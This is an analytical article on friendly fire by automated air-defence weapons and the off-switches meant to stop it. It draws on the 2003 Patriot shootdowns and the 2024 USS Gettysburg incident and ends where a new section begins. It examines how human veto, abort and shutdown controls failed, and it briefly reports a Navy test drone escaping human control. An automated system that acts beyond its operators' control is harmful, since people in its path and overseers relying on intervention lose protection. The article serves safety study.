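# Friendly fire by autonomous weapons, and the off-switches meant to prevent it

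## What friendly fire is and what an off-switch does

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a returning Royal Air Force Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died (*Algorithmic Fratricide*, Small Wars Journal, 2025).

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces by a person or weapon aiming at an enemy. Because the attack must be aimed at an enemy, the definition excludes a rifle going off by accident in a barracks and the deliberate killing of a comrade. The US military also uses a wider term, "unintended engagement". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on autonomous weapons, applies it to any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not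 mean to target, and to collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term therefore covers a mistaken strike on a civilian car, which is not friendly fire.

"AI on blue" is an informal term for friendly fire in which an automated system's own identification or choice of target is a main cause. It is modeled on "blue on blue", a NATO expression from exercises in which blue pennants marked the alliance's units and red ones the Warsaw Pact's. The system need not involve machine learning. In 2003, the Patriot classified targets by rules that engineers had written. Small Wars Journal argues that the same kind of misclassification can now be hidden in training data and model weights.

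Rates of friendly fire are hard to establish. Military literature long repeated a figure of about two percent of casualties. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology, found reliable estimates for only a few cases, and the rate was much higher in each. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24 percent. The share was high partly because so few Americans died in combat from other causes, and partly because friendly fire was easier to detect, since only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which left a trace. Some officers prefer to compare the 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which puts the rate well below one percent.

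According to the same study, troops in older wars could sometimes break off a mistaken attack once they noticed the mistake, but with modern weapons the first shot is often fatal. That is still true, so an off-switch, meaning any way of stopping a weapon, has to act early. How early depends on where in the attack the error arose.

### One engagement, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021). Accounts divide it differently, but a fairly full version is detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire, guide, and assess. Suppose a missile battery is guarding a base and a friendly jet is coming home.

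A friendly jet is already in some danger when the radar first detects it if it appears late, low and from the direction in which the crew expects an attack. (On the ground, the first sign of another unit may be incoming fire, which tends to make people assume the unit is hostile.) The system then joins successive radar blips into a track with a speed, a height and a heading. When a friendly aircraft and an enemy one cross, the software can swap their tracks and give the friendly aircraft the enemy's label. If two radars place the same jet in slightly different positions, the system can show it as two aircraft, one known and one unknown, flying side by side.

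Classification determines what kind of object the track is. For ground combat, *Who Goes There* describes this as a series of increasingly specific questions: whether the object is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, and whether it is foreign-built or American. In air defence, the categories include aircraft, drones and several kinds of missile, and the software classifies an object largely by how it moves. A jet that descends quickly towards a radar can move rather like a missile that homes on radars, and an error of this kind killed the Tornado's crew. Once a jet has been classified as a missile, nobody asks whether it is friendly, because nobody expects a friendly missile to fly at the battery.

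The next step is identification, or working out whose side an object belongs to. A gunner may see at once that an object is a truck and still not know whose it is. Analysts of reconnaissance photographs have an easier task because they can assume that every vehicle parked deep in enemy territory belongs to the enemy, so they only need to work out the model.

Next, a person decides whether to attack, or software decides under rules that a person set. Even a confirmed enemy may not be attacked, because it is out of range or less urgent than something nearer. If the battery has correctly listed the friendly jet as unknown, but the rule in force treats unknowns as hostile, the mistake happens at this step.

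An operator who understands the situation correctly can still select the neighbouring symbol on a crowded screen. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in the overwhelming majority of fratricides, the weapon went where the shooter pointed it, but the shooter had pointed it at the wrong place. Munitions that look for their target after launch add another risk, because they can lock on to a friend who wanders into the seeker's "acquisition basket", the American directive's term for the space in which the seeker can lock on. The directive describes "fire and forget" weapons as relying on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in that space.

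The last step is assessment, which means judging whether the target is gone and whether to fire again. Mistaking a hit for a miss leads to a second shot, and mistaking a downed friendly aircraft for an enemy leaves the fault uncorrected when the next aircraft arrives. Earlier events can also affect later judgments. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aeroplane hostile, though nobody had taught them to.

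Correct information at any one of these steps can prevent the accident, so different remedies can prevent many of the same accidents. The makers of a navigation network and the makers of an identification device may each claim that their product would prevent 75 percent of fratricides, and both may be right. In one computer simulation of land combat, fratricide was eliminated entirely when the forces had perfect knowledge of everyone's position, and also when they had perfect identification instead.

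### How forces tell friend from foe

No method of identification is perfect, so forces combine several. The best known is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender's equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft recognises the code and transmits a coded answer. The defender's equipment checks the answer and marks the track as a friend. The American Mark XII works this way. IFF has a long range and costs relatively little per aircraft because the target cooperates. However, it is useful only when nearly every platform in the theatre carries the equipment, and its transmissions can reveal the sender's position.

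*Who Goes There* calls cooperative systems "really just friend identifiers". A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can have several explanations. The aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner, or a friend whose transponder is broken, holds yesterday's code, or is switched off to keep the enemy from detecting it. Jamming or a hill may also have blocked the question or the reply.

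The probability that a silent aircraft is friendly depends on what share of the aircraft are hostile. Suppose that 100 aircraft approach a base, 95 of them friendly and 5 hostile, that 4 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, and that hostile aircraft never answer. About 3.8 friendly and 5 hostile aircraft will be silent, so the probability that a silent aircraft is friendly is 3.8 / 8.8, or about 43 percent. If only one of the 100 aircraft is hostile, about four friendly aircraft and one hostile aircraft will be silent, and the probability rises to about 80 percent. A rule of firing on silent aircraft would then mostly kill friends, even though the transponders work as well as before.

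Procedures help prevent some friendly fire. Air commanders assign returning aircraft corridors, heights and times, and defenders treat aircraft that keep to them as probably friendly. Armies try to draw the boundaries between major commands along rivers or ridges, so that neighbouring units have less need to communicate across them. Forces that depart from the expected pattern risk being fired on by their own side. In the Gulf War, some American armoured personnel carriers got lost and cut across the general direction of advance, and their own side mistook them for Iraqis.

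Shared position data, which units send each other over radio networks, would have helped those crews, provided they knew their own positions. When artillery fire went astray in the Second World War, it was often because an observer had located the target correctly relative to himself but misreported his own position.

Visual recognition can be done by eye, by thermal sight or by image-recognition software. Many weapons now reach much farther than anyone can see well enough to tell the sides apart, and the type of equipment no longer reveals which side it belongs to, as it did when NATO faced the Warsaw Pact. In 1991 Syria, an ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France. Most of the specialists the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed thought that no single passive sensor would be adequate, but that a combination of several might be.

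Rules of engagement decide what happens to tracks that remain ambiguous. An aircraft carrier is extremely valuable and a single attacker can cripple it, so in wartime the US Navy presumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise. Fighters defending a wide area presume that it is not hostile, because an enemy who slips past them will meet further layers of defence. Fear, like the carrier's rule, makes crews more likely to fire on an ambiguous target. Data from the US Army's National Training Center show that fratricide falls as ranges shorten, but rises again at very close range, where crews are desperate. A machine has no fear, but somebody chooses the confidence level at which it fires, and that choice involves the same trade-off between hitting a friend and letting an enemy through.

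Past some point, stricter safeguards against friendly fire lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. After the Gulf War, some alleged that overly strict identification rules had allowed an Iraqi fighter to escape, and that it later shot down a US jet. The Pentagon disputed this and thought a surface-to-air missile was more likely responsible.

### Faults that need different remedies

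A battery that labels a friendly jet as a missile has misidentified it, and better sensors, better training data or a second source of information may fix that. Those changes won't help a battery that identifies aircraft correctly but has the wrong rules or settings, such as one that accurately reports an aircraft as unknown while running the carrier's rule in airspace full of returning friendly aircraft. Whoever writes and checks the settings has to fix that fault. A third fault is a system that keeps firing when someone tells it to stop. Fixing it requires work on the control path: the link, the software that receives the command, and the physical means of cutting power or stopping fire.

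Clear cases of the last fault are scarce. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion article, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard rescued the captain. This case is at best similar, because humans lost control of the drone's movement but it fired no weapon.

The American directive uses the word "failure" for all such problems, with causes including human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. It expressly rules out protecting friendly forces by having a weapon that never fires.

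### In the loop, on the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the terms more loosely, using "in the loop" for direct human involvement in a process, "on the loop" for human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" for no human at all. The stricter definitions make clear what happens when the person does not respond, whether because of distraction, doubt or a dead radio link. A weapon that needs approval holds fire, which may let a real attack through. A weapon that needs a veto fires, even if the target is a returning friendly jet.

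The American directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds its own way to them. No American rule requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though Pentagon officials and others often cite one.

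Other governments and organisations define autonomous weapons differently, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says nobody can agree on a definition. The American directive may also change, since President Trump ordered an updated version in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

Air defences that meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, or come very near it, have existed for decades. Some ships carry guns that, in automatic mode, search for incoming missiles, track them and open fire by themselves, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode can engage unless its crew intervenes. The practice may now spread further. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revised US targeting doctrine in which AI may initiate actions while a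 person monitors, where previously the person initiated them. A weapon can also become autonomous in flight. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Designers have to decide beforehand what an uncrewed system will do when it loses its control link, which is called its lost-link behaviour.

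### The four kinds of off-switch

Any off-switch has to work within the engagement window, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and the ship must destroy it at least 5 kilometres away. The missile covers those 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If the interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, the ship has to fire within 40 seconds of detection. If tracking, classification and identification take 25 of those seconds, a person has 15 seconds to object. If the missile flies twice as fast, the window is only 15 seconds and closes before identification is complete.

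A veto is a person's refusal of a single engagement, made after the target is identified but before the weapon is fired. An operator in the loop vetoes by withholding approval, while one on the loop must intervene before the system fires. This is the cleanest way to stop an engagement because nothing has been launched yet. It helps only if the operator has information that the system lacks, such as a call from the air base saying that two jets are returning, because an operator who sees only the label "missile" has little reason to refuse.

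An abort cancels an engagement after release, during the guidance step, for instance by diverting the missile or destroying it in flight. It requires a munition that can still receive commands, a working link and enough flight time for someone to notice the error. In the ship's case, that time is 10 seconds at most. A shell ordinarily can't be aborted once the gun has fired it.

A shutdown disables a whole weapon system, or its power to fire, and can come at any step. It suits faults that will repeat, because a veto spares only one aircraft and the same bad setting still endangers the next. A shutdown also exposes whatever the battery was protecting, and it may not stop missiles already in the air. If the system does not respond to commands, a shutdown works only when it bypasses the failing part.

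An automatic limit is a bound on time, area or target type that people set before activation. The weapon stops when it reaches the bound, such as the edge of a map square or the end of a twenty-minute period. This requires no human command, so the limit can still work when the link is down and the operator is looking elsewhere. But a limit on time or area does not distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones, so it does not protect a friendly patrol that strays into the square in the nineteenth minute.

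## What official inquiries found about friendly-fire shootdowns

The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute to veto the shot. Much of the public evidence on why they fired comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

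### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself, and the crew fired.

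The junior defence minister who presented the summary to Parliament said the battery had misidentified the jet "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004). Because the crew had complied with their rules, the Board had to look for causes in the rules, the software and the way commanders had set up the battery.

The first problem was that the Patriot computer used very broad criteria to classify targets as anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

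The lack of an IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for classifying the aircraft. The crew's query was therefore not an independent check on that classification, because the dead transponder that contributed to the error also left the query unanswered. The Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

Nobody on the British side knew that the jet's IFF was not working. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit did not display. Aircrew had a procedure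 for returning with a failed IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The Board also considered the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

The battery also had an IFF problem. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. Loading the codes might not have saved this jet, however. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the jet would not have sent a Mode 1 reply either.

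The Board also listed "Autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a cause, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that its software fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. The crew could veto an engagement, but they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace and had very little information that the system lacked. The Board thought that seeing the wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The isolation may also have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes.

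Patriot crews had also learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little training on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms. The Board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting would have let a missile get closer to the radar and the people around it.

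The Board also faulted the planners. The Tornado had kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but the planners had set these without considering where the Patriot batteries stood or the arcs their missiles covered. Most of the recommendations the Ministry of Defence published concern IFF and airspace coordination. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and reply with a controlling authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should come on in every failure mode. Either measure might have alerted the crew that their transponder was not transmitting. For the Patriot, an American system, the Board recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

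### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy one, attacked it. Nobody was hurt. Accounts of the damage differ. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, writes that the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the fighter bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave the incident one sentence in its public summary, with no timings. Its full report is classified.

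The pilot chose the target in this case, but did so because the Patriot's radar had mistakenly locked on to the jet. According to Ding, pilots were already afraid of flying in airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Whatever the coalition had done to help batteries recognise friendly aircraft, this pilot had no effective way to tell that the radar below was American.

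By the third incident, on 2 April, commanders had added an off-switch, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's work on the 2003 accidents. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system fired.

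On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. According to Ding, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at the battalion's command post wanted to prepare for an engagement and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

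The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the jet, killing the pilot.

The standby setting was a partial shutdown that left the radar and computers running. It prevented the launchers from firing until the director lifted it. To lift it, he had to order the launchers readied, and in the mode the batteries were in, that order also released them to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have provided the missing safeguard, because someone would still have had to approve firing after the launchers were ready.

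Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites another account, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In that account, the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Both accounts may describe the same order, since readying the launchers amounted to approving the shot, or they may disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Operators who approve too readily need better information or training, while preventing unintended launches requires different controls. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents, which seems to be the case here.

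An Army board of inquiry later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch, when the board judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the reasoning was plainly hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He gives no figure for the time available, but notes that ballistic missile engagements often move too fast for a battery to seek permission from higher up. An abort was physically possible, but someone would have had to start doubting the target during the interceptor's flight, and everyone had seen it displayed as a missile.

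### Crews who trusted the system

The Defense Science Board task force called the Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight with confirmed success and the ninth with probable success, and none caused any damage or loss of life. Batteries that had been switched off would have let those missiles through.

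The task force was sharply critical on friendly fire. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships lacked the links and software to exchange and match their tracks routinely, although people tended to assume they did so. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust it. That design suits heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 friendly sorties outnumbered ballistic missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one.

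In his account of how trust in the Patriot's automatic mode grew, Hawley says a contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American missile defence of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace where misclassification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

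In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to take part in every step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot shot one down, and the Army came home very pleased with the system. It then reduced the experience of its crews and the amount of training they received. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper that drew on existing research to warn about automation in air defence. More than a decade later, he recalls, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for that conversation, but he wrote the paper eleven years before the accidents.

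Hawley describes the operator's work at the console as a job that people do badly. Major General Michael Vane, then a commander at the Army's air-defence centre, called it "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email. During that minute, the operator has to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly. The automatic mode gave operators few points at which to intervene, short of stopping the engagement altogether. According to the Army's own board of inquiry, training had emphasised rote drills over critical thinking, so crews had learned to follow the system's procedure and had rarely practised questioning its results. Hawley concludes that a supervised weapon is fully automatic in practice if its crew is inadequately trained.

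This explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, up to a point. The Patriot crew believed the symbol, as they had been taught to. But a more suspicious crew would still have had no reply from the jet, no Mode 1 codes and no view of the surrounding airspace, so it is hard to see what evidence they could have used to question the symbol. They could have waited, and the Board thought that waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown.

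Excessive trust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The launchers were on standby because commanders had stopped trusting the system. The director instead failed to understand how the automation would respond to his order. Hawley treats this understanding as a separate requirement: operators often need deep knowledge of a complex system to intervene in it properly, so more automation can call for more training.

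The two sources also disagree about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to allow it. Hawley supports better training but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon, and he has seen officials treat "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to meet the requirement for human control. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because operators who insist on examining every shot could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

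The Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to query the system about its classifications. It also added people to oversee engagement decisions. According to Hawley, however, training was not substantially longer by 2017, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Brookings, citing the Army's air-defence manual, reports that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They may use either manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic.

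This rule would prevent a Patriot from automatically firing at something it had correctly classified as an aircraft, but it gives no protection when the classification is wrong. In 2003 the software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18's ghost track a ballistic missile, so the new rule would still have allowed automatic fire in both engagements.

### Faults set years before

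Ding looks for causes in the software contract, written a decade or two before the accident, rather than in the crew and their training. American military software has typically been developed by what engineers call the waterfall method. Officials write the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and soldiers try the result near the end, when it is too late to rework the basic design. He argues that this leads to accidents because controls turn out confusing and developers miss hazards that a user would have noticed early. When testers do find a hazard, fixing it costs too much or takes too long, so the weapon goes into service with it.

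Ding's best evidence on the Patriot is that operational tests had already revealed that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. Ding takes this detail from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written widely on autonomous weapons. It also helps explain why known IFF faults were never fixed, which had puzzled the Defense Science Board. In Ding's reading, Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, built components to technical specifications from the mid-1980s onwards and left operators to cope with the remaining problems.

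The Army Research Laboratory's own review reached a broadly similar conclusion. It began as the "Patriot Vigilance Project", an investigation of whether operators had been alert enough. After widening its scope to twenty years of the system's history, it warned against blaming operators too much and pointed to faulty initial concepts that had become difficult and expensive to correct. Hawley led that work, and Ding interviewed or quoted him repeatedly, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Hawley is the source, for instance, of the story that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

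The same disconnect between builders and users can stop a weapon from firing when it should. In February 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

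Ding's other main case of a weapon firing wrongly is the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. This was an unintended engagement rather than friendly fire, but it contrasts with the Patriot cases because the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks targets and helps the crew assign weapons to them, correctly showed the aircraft climbing. The crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, and the captain decided to fire four minutes after it appeared on radar.

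One explanation is that Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves, in combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Another possible explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. It was first labelled 4474, but Aegis may have automatically switched it to a number entered by another American ship and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending.

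Ding tests his argument against two established ones. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will eventually fail through interactions nobody foresaw. Ding concedes that the ghost tracks fit this theory fairly well, since testers would have struggled to discover them in advance. The rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier deck crews, which manage dangerous technology safely through experience and habitual wariness. Ding counters that even expert Patriot operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. This goes somewhat further than the RAF Board, which thought that a fuller picture of the airspace, or simply a delay, would probably have helped.

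A more serious problem is that the waterfall was the usual method. It also produced systems that never shot at a friend, and a set of accidents can't be used to measure how much the method added to the risk. For comparison, Ding includes one success, a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and relied on during the Kabul evacuation of 2021. He acknowledges that this was one operation, and the software planned flights rather than choosing targets. His evidence that the anti-radiation missile error was known and uncorrected is sound even without the general theory. Before the war began, someone had the information needed to prevent the Tornado's loss, but the crew at the console did not receive it.

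### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea in December 2024, also used the Aegis combat system. The Navy released its 152-page command investigation a year later with many of the conclusions redacted. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length.

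The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group. Hours earlier the group had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), two Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew first tagged them as unknown, then mistook them for cruise missiles. Within about a minute the ship fired an SM-2 missile at each.

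The crew of the leading jet saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected moments before it hit, and both survived. The crew of the jet behind them watched the explosion, saw another launch, and lit their afterburners. The pilot asked for one more second before ejecting, and the second missile's motor burned out. It passed one or two plane-lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

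Nearly every aid to identification had failed or was unavailable. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been breaking down intermittently for weeks, and the watch team did not know it wasn't working. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had taken no part in planning the day's strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group.

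As with the Tornado, the people who received no IFF reply from a friendly aircraft did not know that broken equipment was the cause. The fault in 2003 was on the jet, but in 2024 it was on the ship, so it endangered every returning aircraft.

People made the decision to fire. The investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had little awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. They also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

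There were ways to stop the Gettysburg from firing. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet". Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Yet the investigators found, as quoted by Air Force Times, that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement. According to TWZ, some calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. An order at the end of those five minutes would have come too late for either jet, but it could still have mattered to a third Super Hornet, which the ship had also targeted but did not fire on.

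Official accounts differ on how far the software was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names a lack of integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people willing to challenge a superior's mistake) and a lack of cohesion in the group, but not the equipment. Navy officers, however, told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That spending is decent evidence that the Navy regards software as part of the problem.

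Ding noticed a similar slant in the official report on the Vincennes, which refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that built the combat system. He suspects that military boards, staffed by operational officers, tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. Whatever the motive, an inquiry that examines only the people commanding or operating the system will overstate their part in the accident.

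The US lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Early commentary blamed an automated Patriot, but later press reports, citing unnamed sources, blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. If the later reports are right, a person chose the targets, and the case is more like the Gettysburg shootdown than the Tornado shootdown. Unnamed sources aren't enough to establish that, but without a final official finding, the losses shouldn't be counted as an automation failure either.

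### How often it happens, and compared with what

Friendly fire is common even without automation. It caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. That figure is not directly comparable to those quoted for the Patriot, which are shares of engagements rather than deaths.

Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 percent. Ding counts three incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 percent, but appears to include the case in which an F-16 hit a Patriot. Ding's figure is close to the Gulf War's 24 percent only by coincidence.

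Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two Patriot shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would make the rate per observation even lower. The 18 percent figure, though rough with so few cases, is the relevant one for a commander deciding whether to believe a Patriot that is about to fire, while the rate per sortie is more relevant to a pilot wondering whether it is safe to fly home. Nobody tested people firing by hand under the same conditions, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

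| Case | Who identified the target | Who fired | Time available | Could anyone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003 | Patriot software, as an anti-radiation missile | Patriot crew | About one minute | Yes, by a veto |
| Patriot battery attacked by a US F-16, 25 March 2003 | F-16 pilot, after the Patriot's radar locked on | F-16 pilot | Not stated | Yes, if the pilot had held fire |
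| US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003 | Patriot software, as a ballistic missile | A launcher, automatically, in Hawley's account; an operator approved the shot in the one Brookings cites | Not stated | Yes, by keeping launchers on standby; an Army board thought an abort was possible too |
| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Gettysburg's crew, with faulty IFF | Gettysburg, on its captain's decision | Not stated; both launches came within about a minute | Yes, by a veto; no order to stop came for almost five minutes |

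The last column makes stopping look easier than it was. Investigators already know the target was friendly when they ask whether someone could have held fire, but nobody involved in these incidents knew that while there was still time to stop.

Inquiries also begin with a loss. Boards don't convene when a Patriot crew looks twice at a symbol and lets a friendly jet land, or when the software correctly rejects a track that a frightened operator would have fired on. So inquiries can show how a safeguard failed, but not how often it works or whether automation has saved more friendly aircraft than it has destroyed. The third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on, is a rare public example of a shootdown that was avoided. The public knows about it only because investigators were looking into the two shots the ship did take.

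## What tests show about machines telling friend from foe

Testers know beforehand what every object is, so they can count recognition software's correct answers as well as its errors. But most published tests measure whether the software can tell a tank from a truck, or one model of tank from another, and seldom whether it can tell which side a tank belongs to.

### From sensor data to a label

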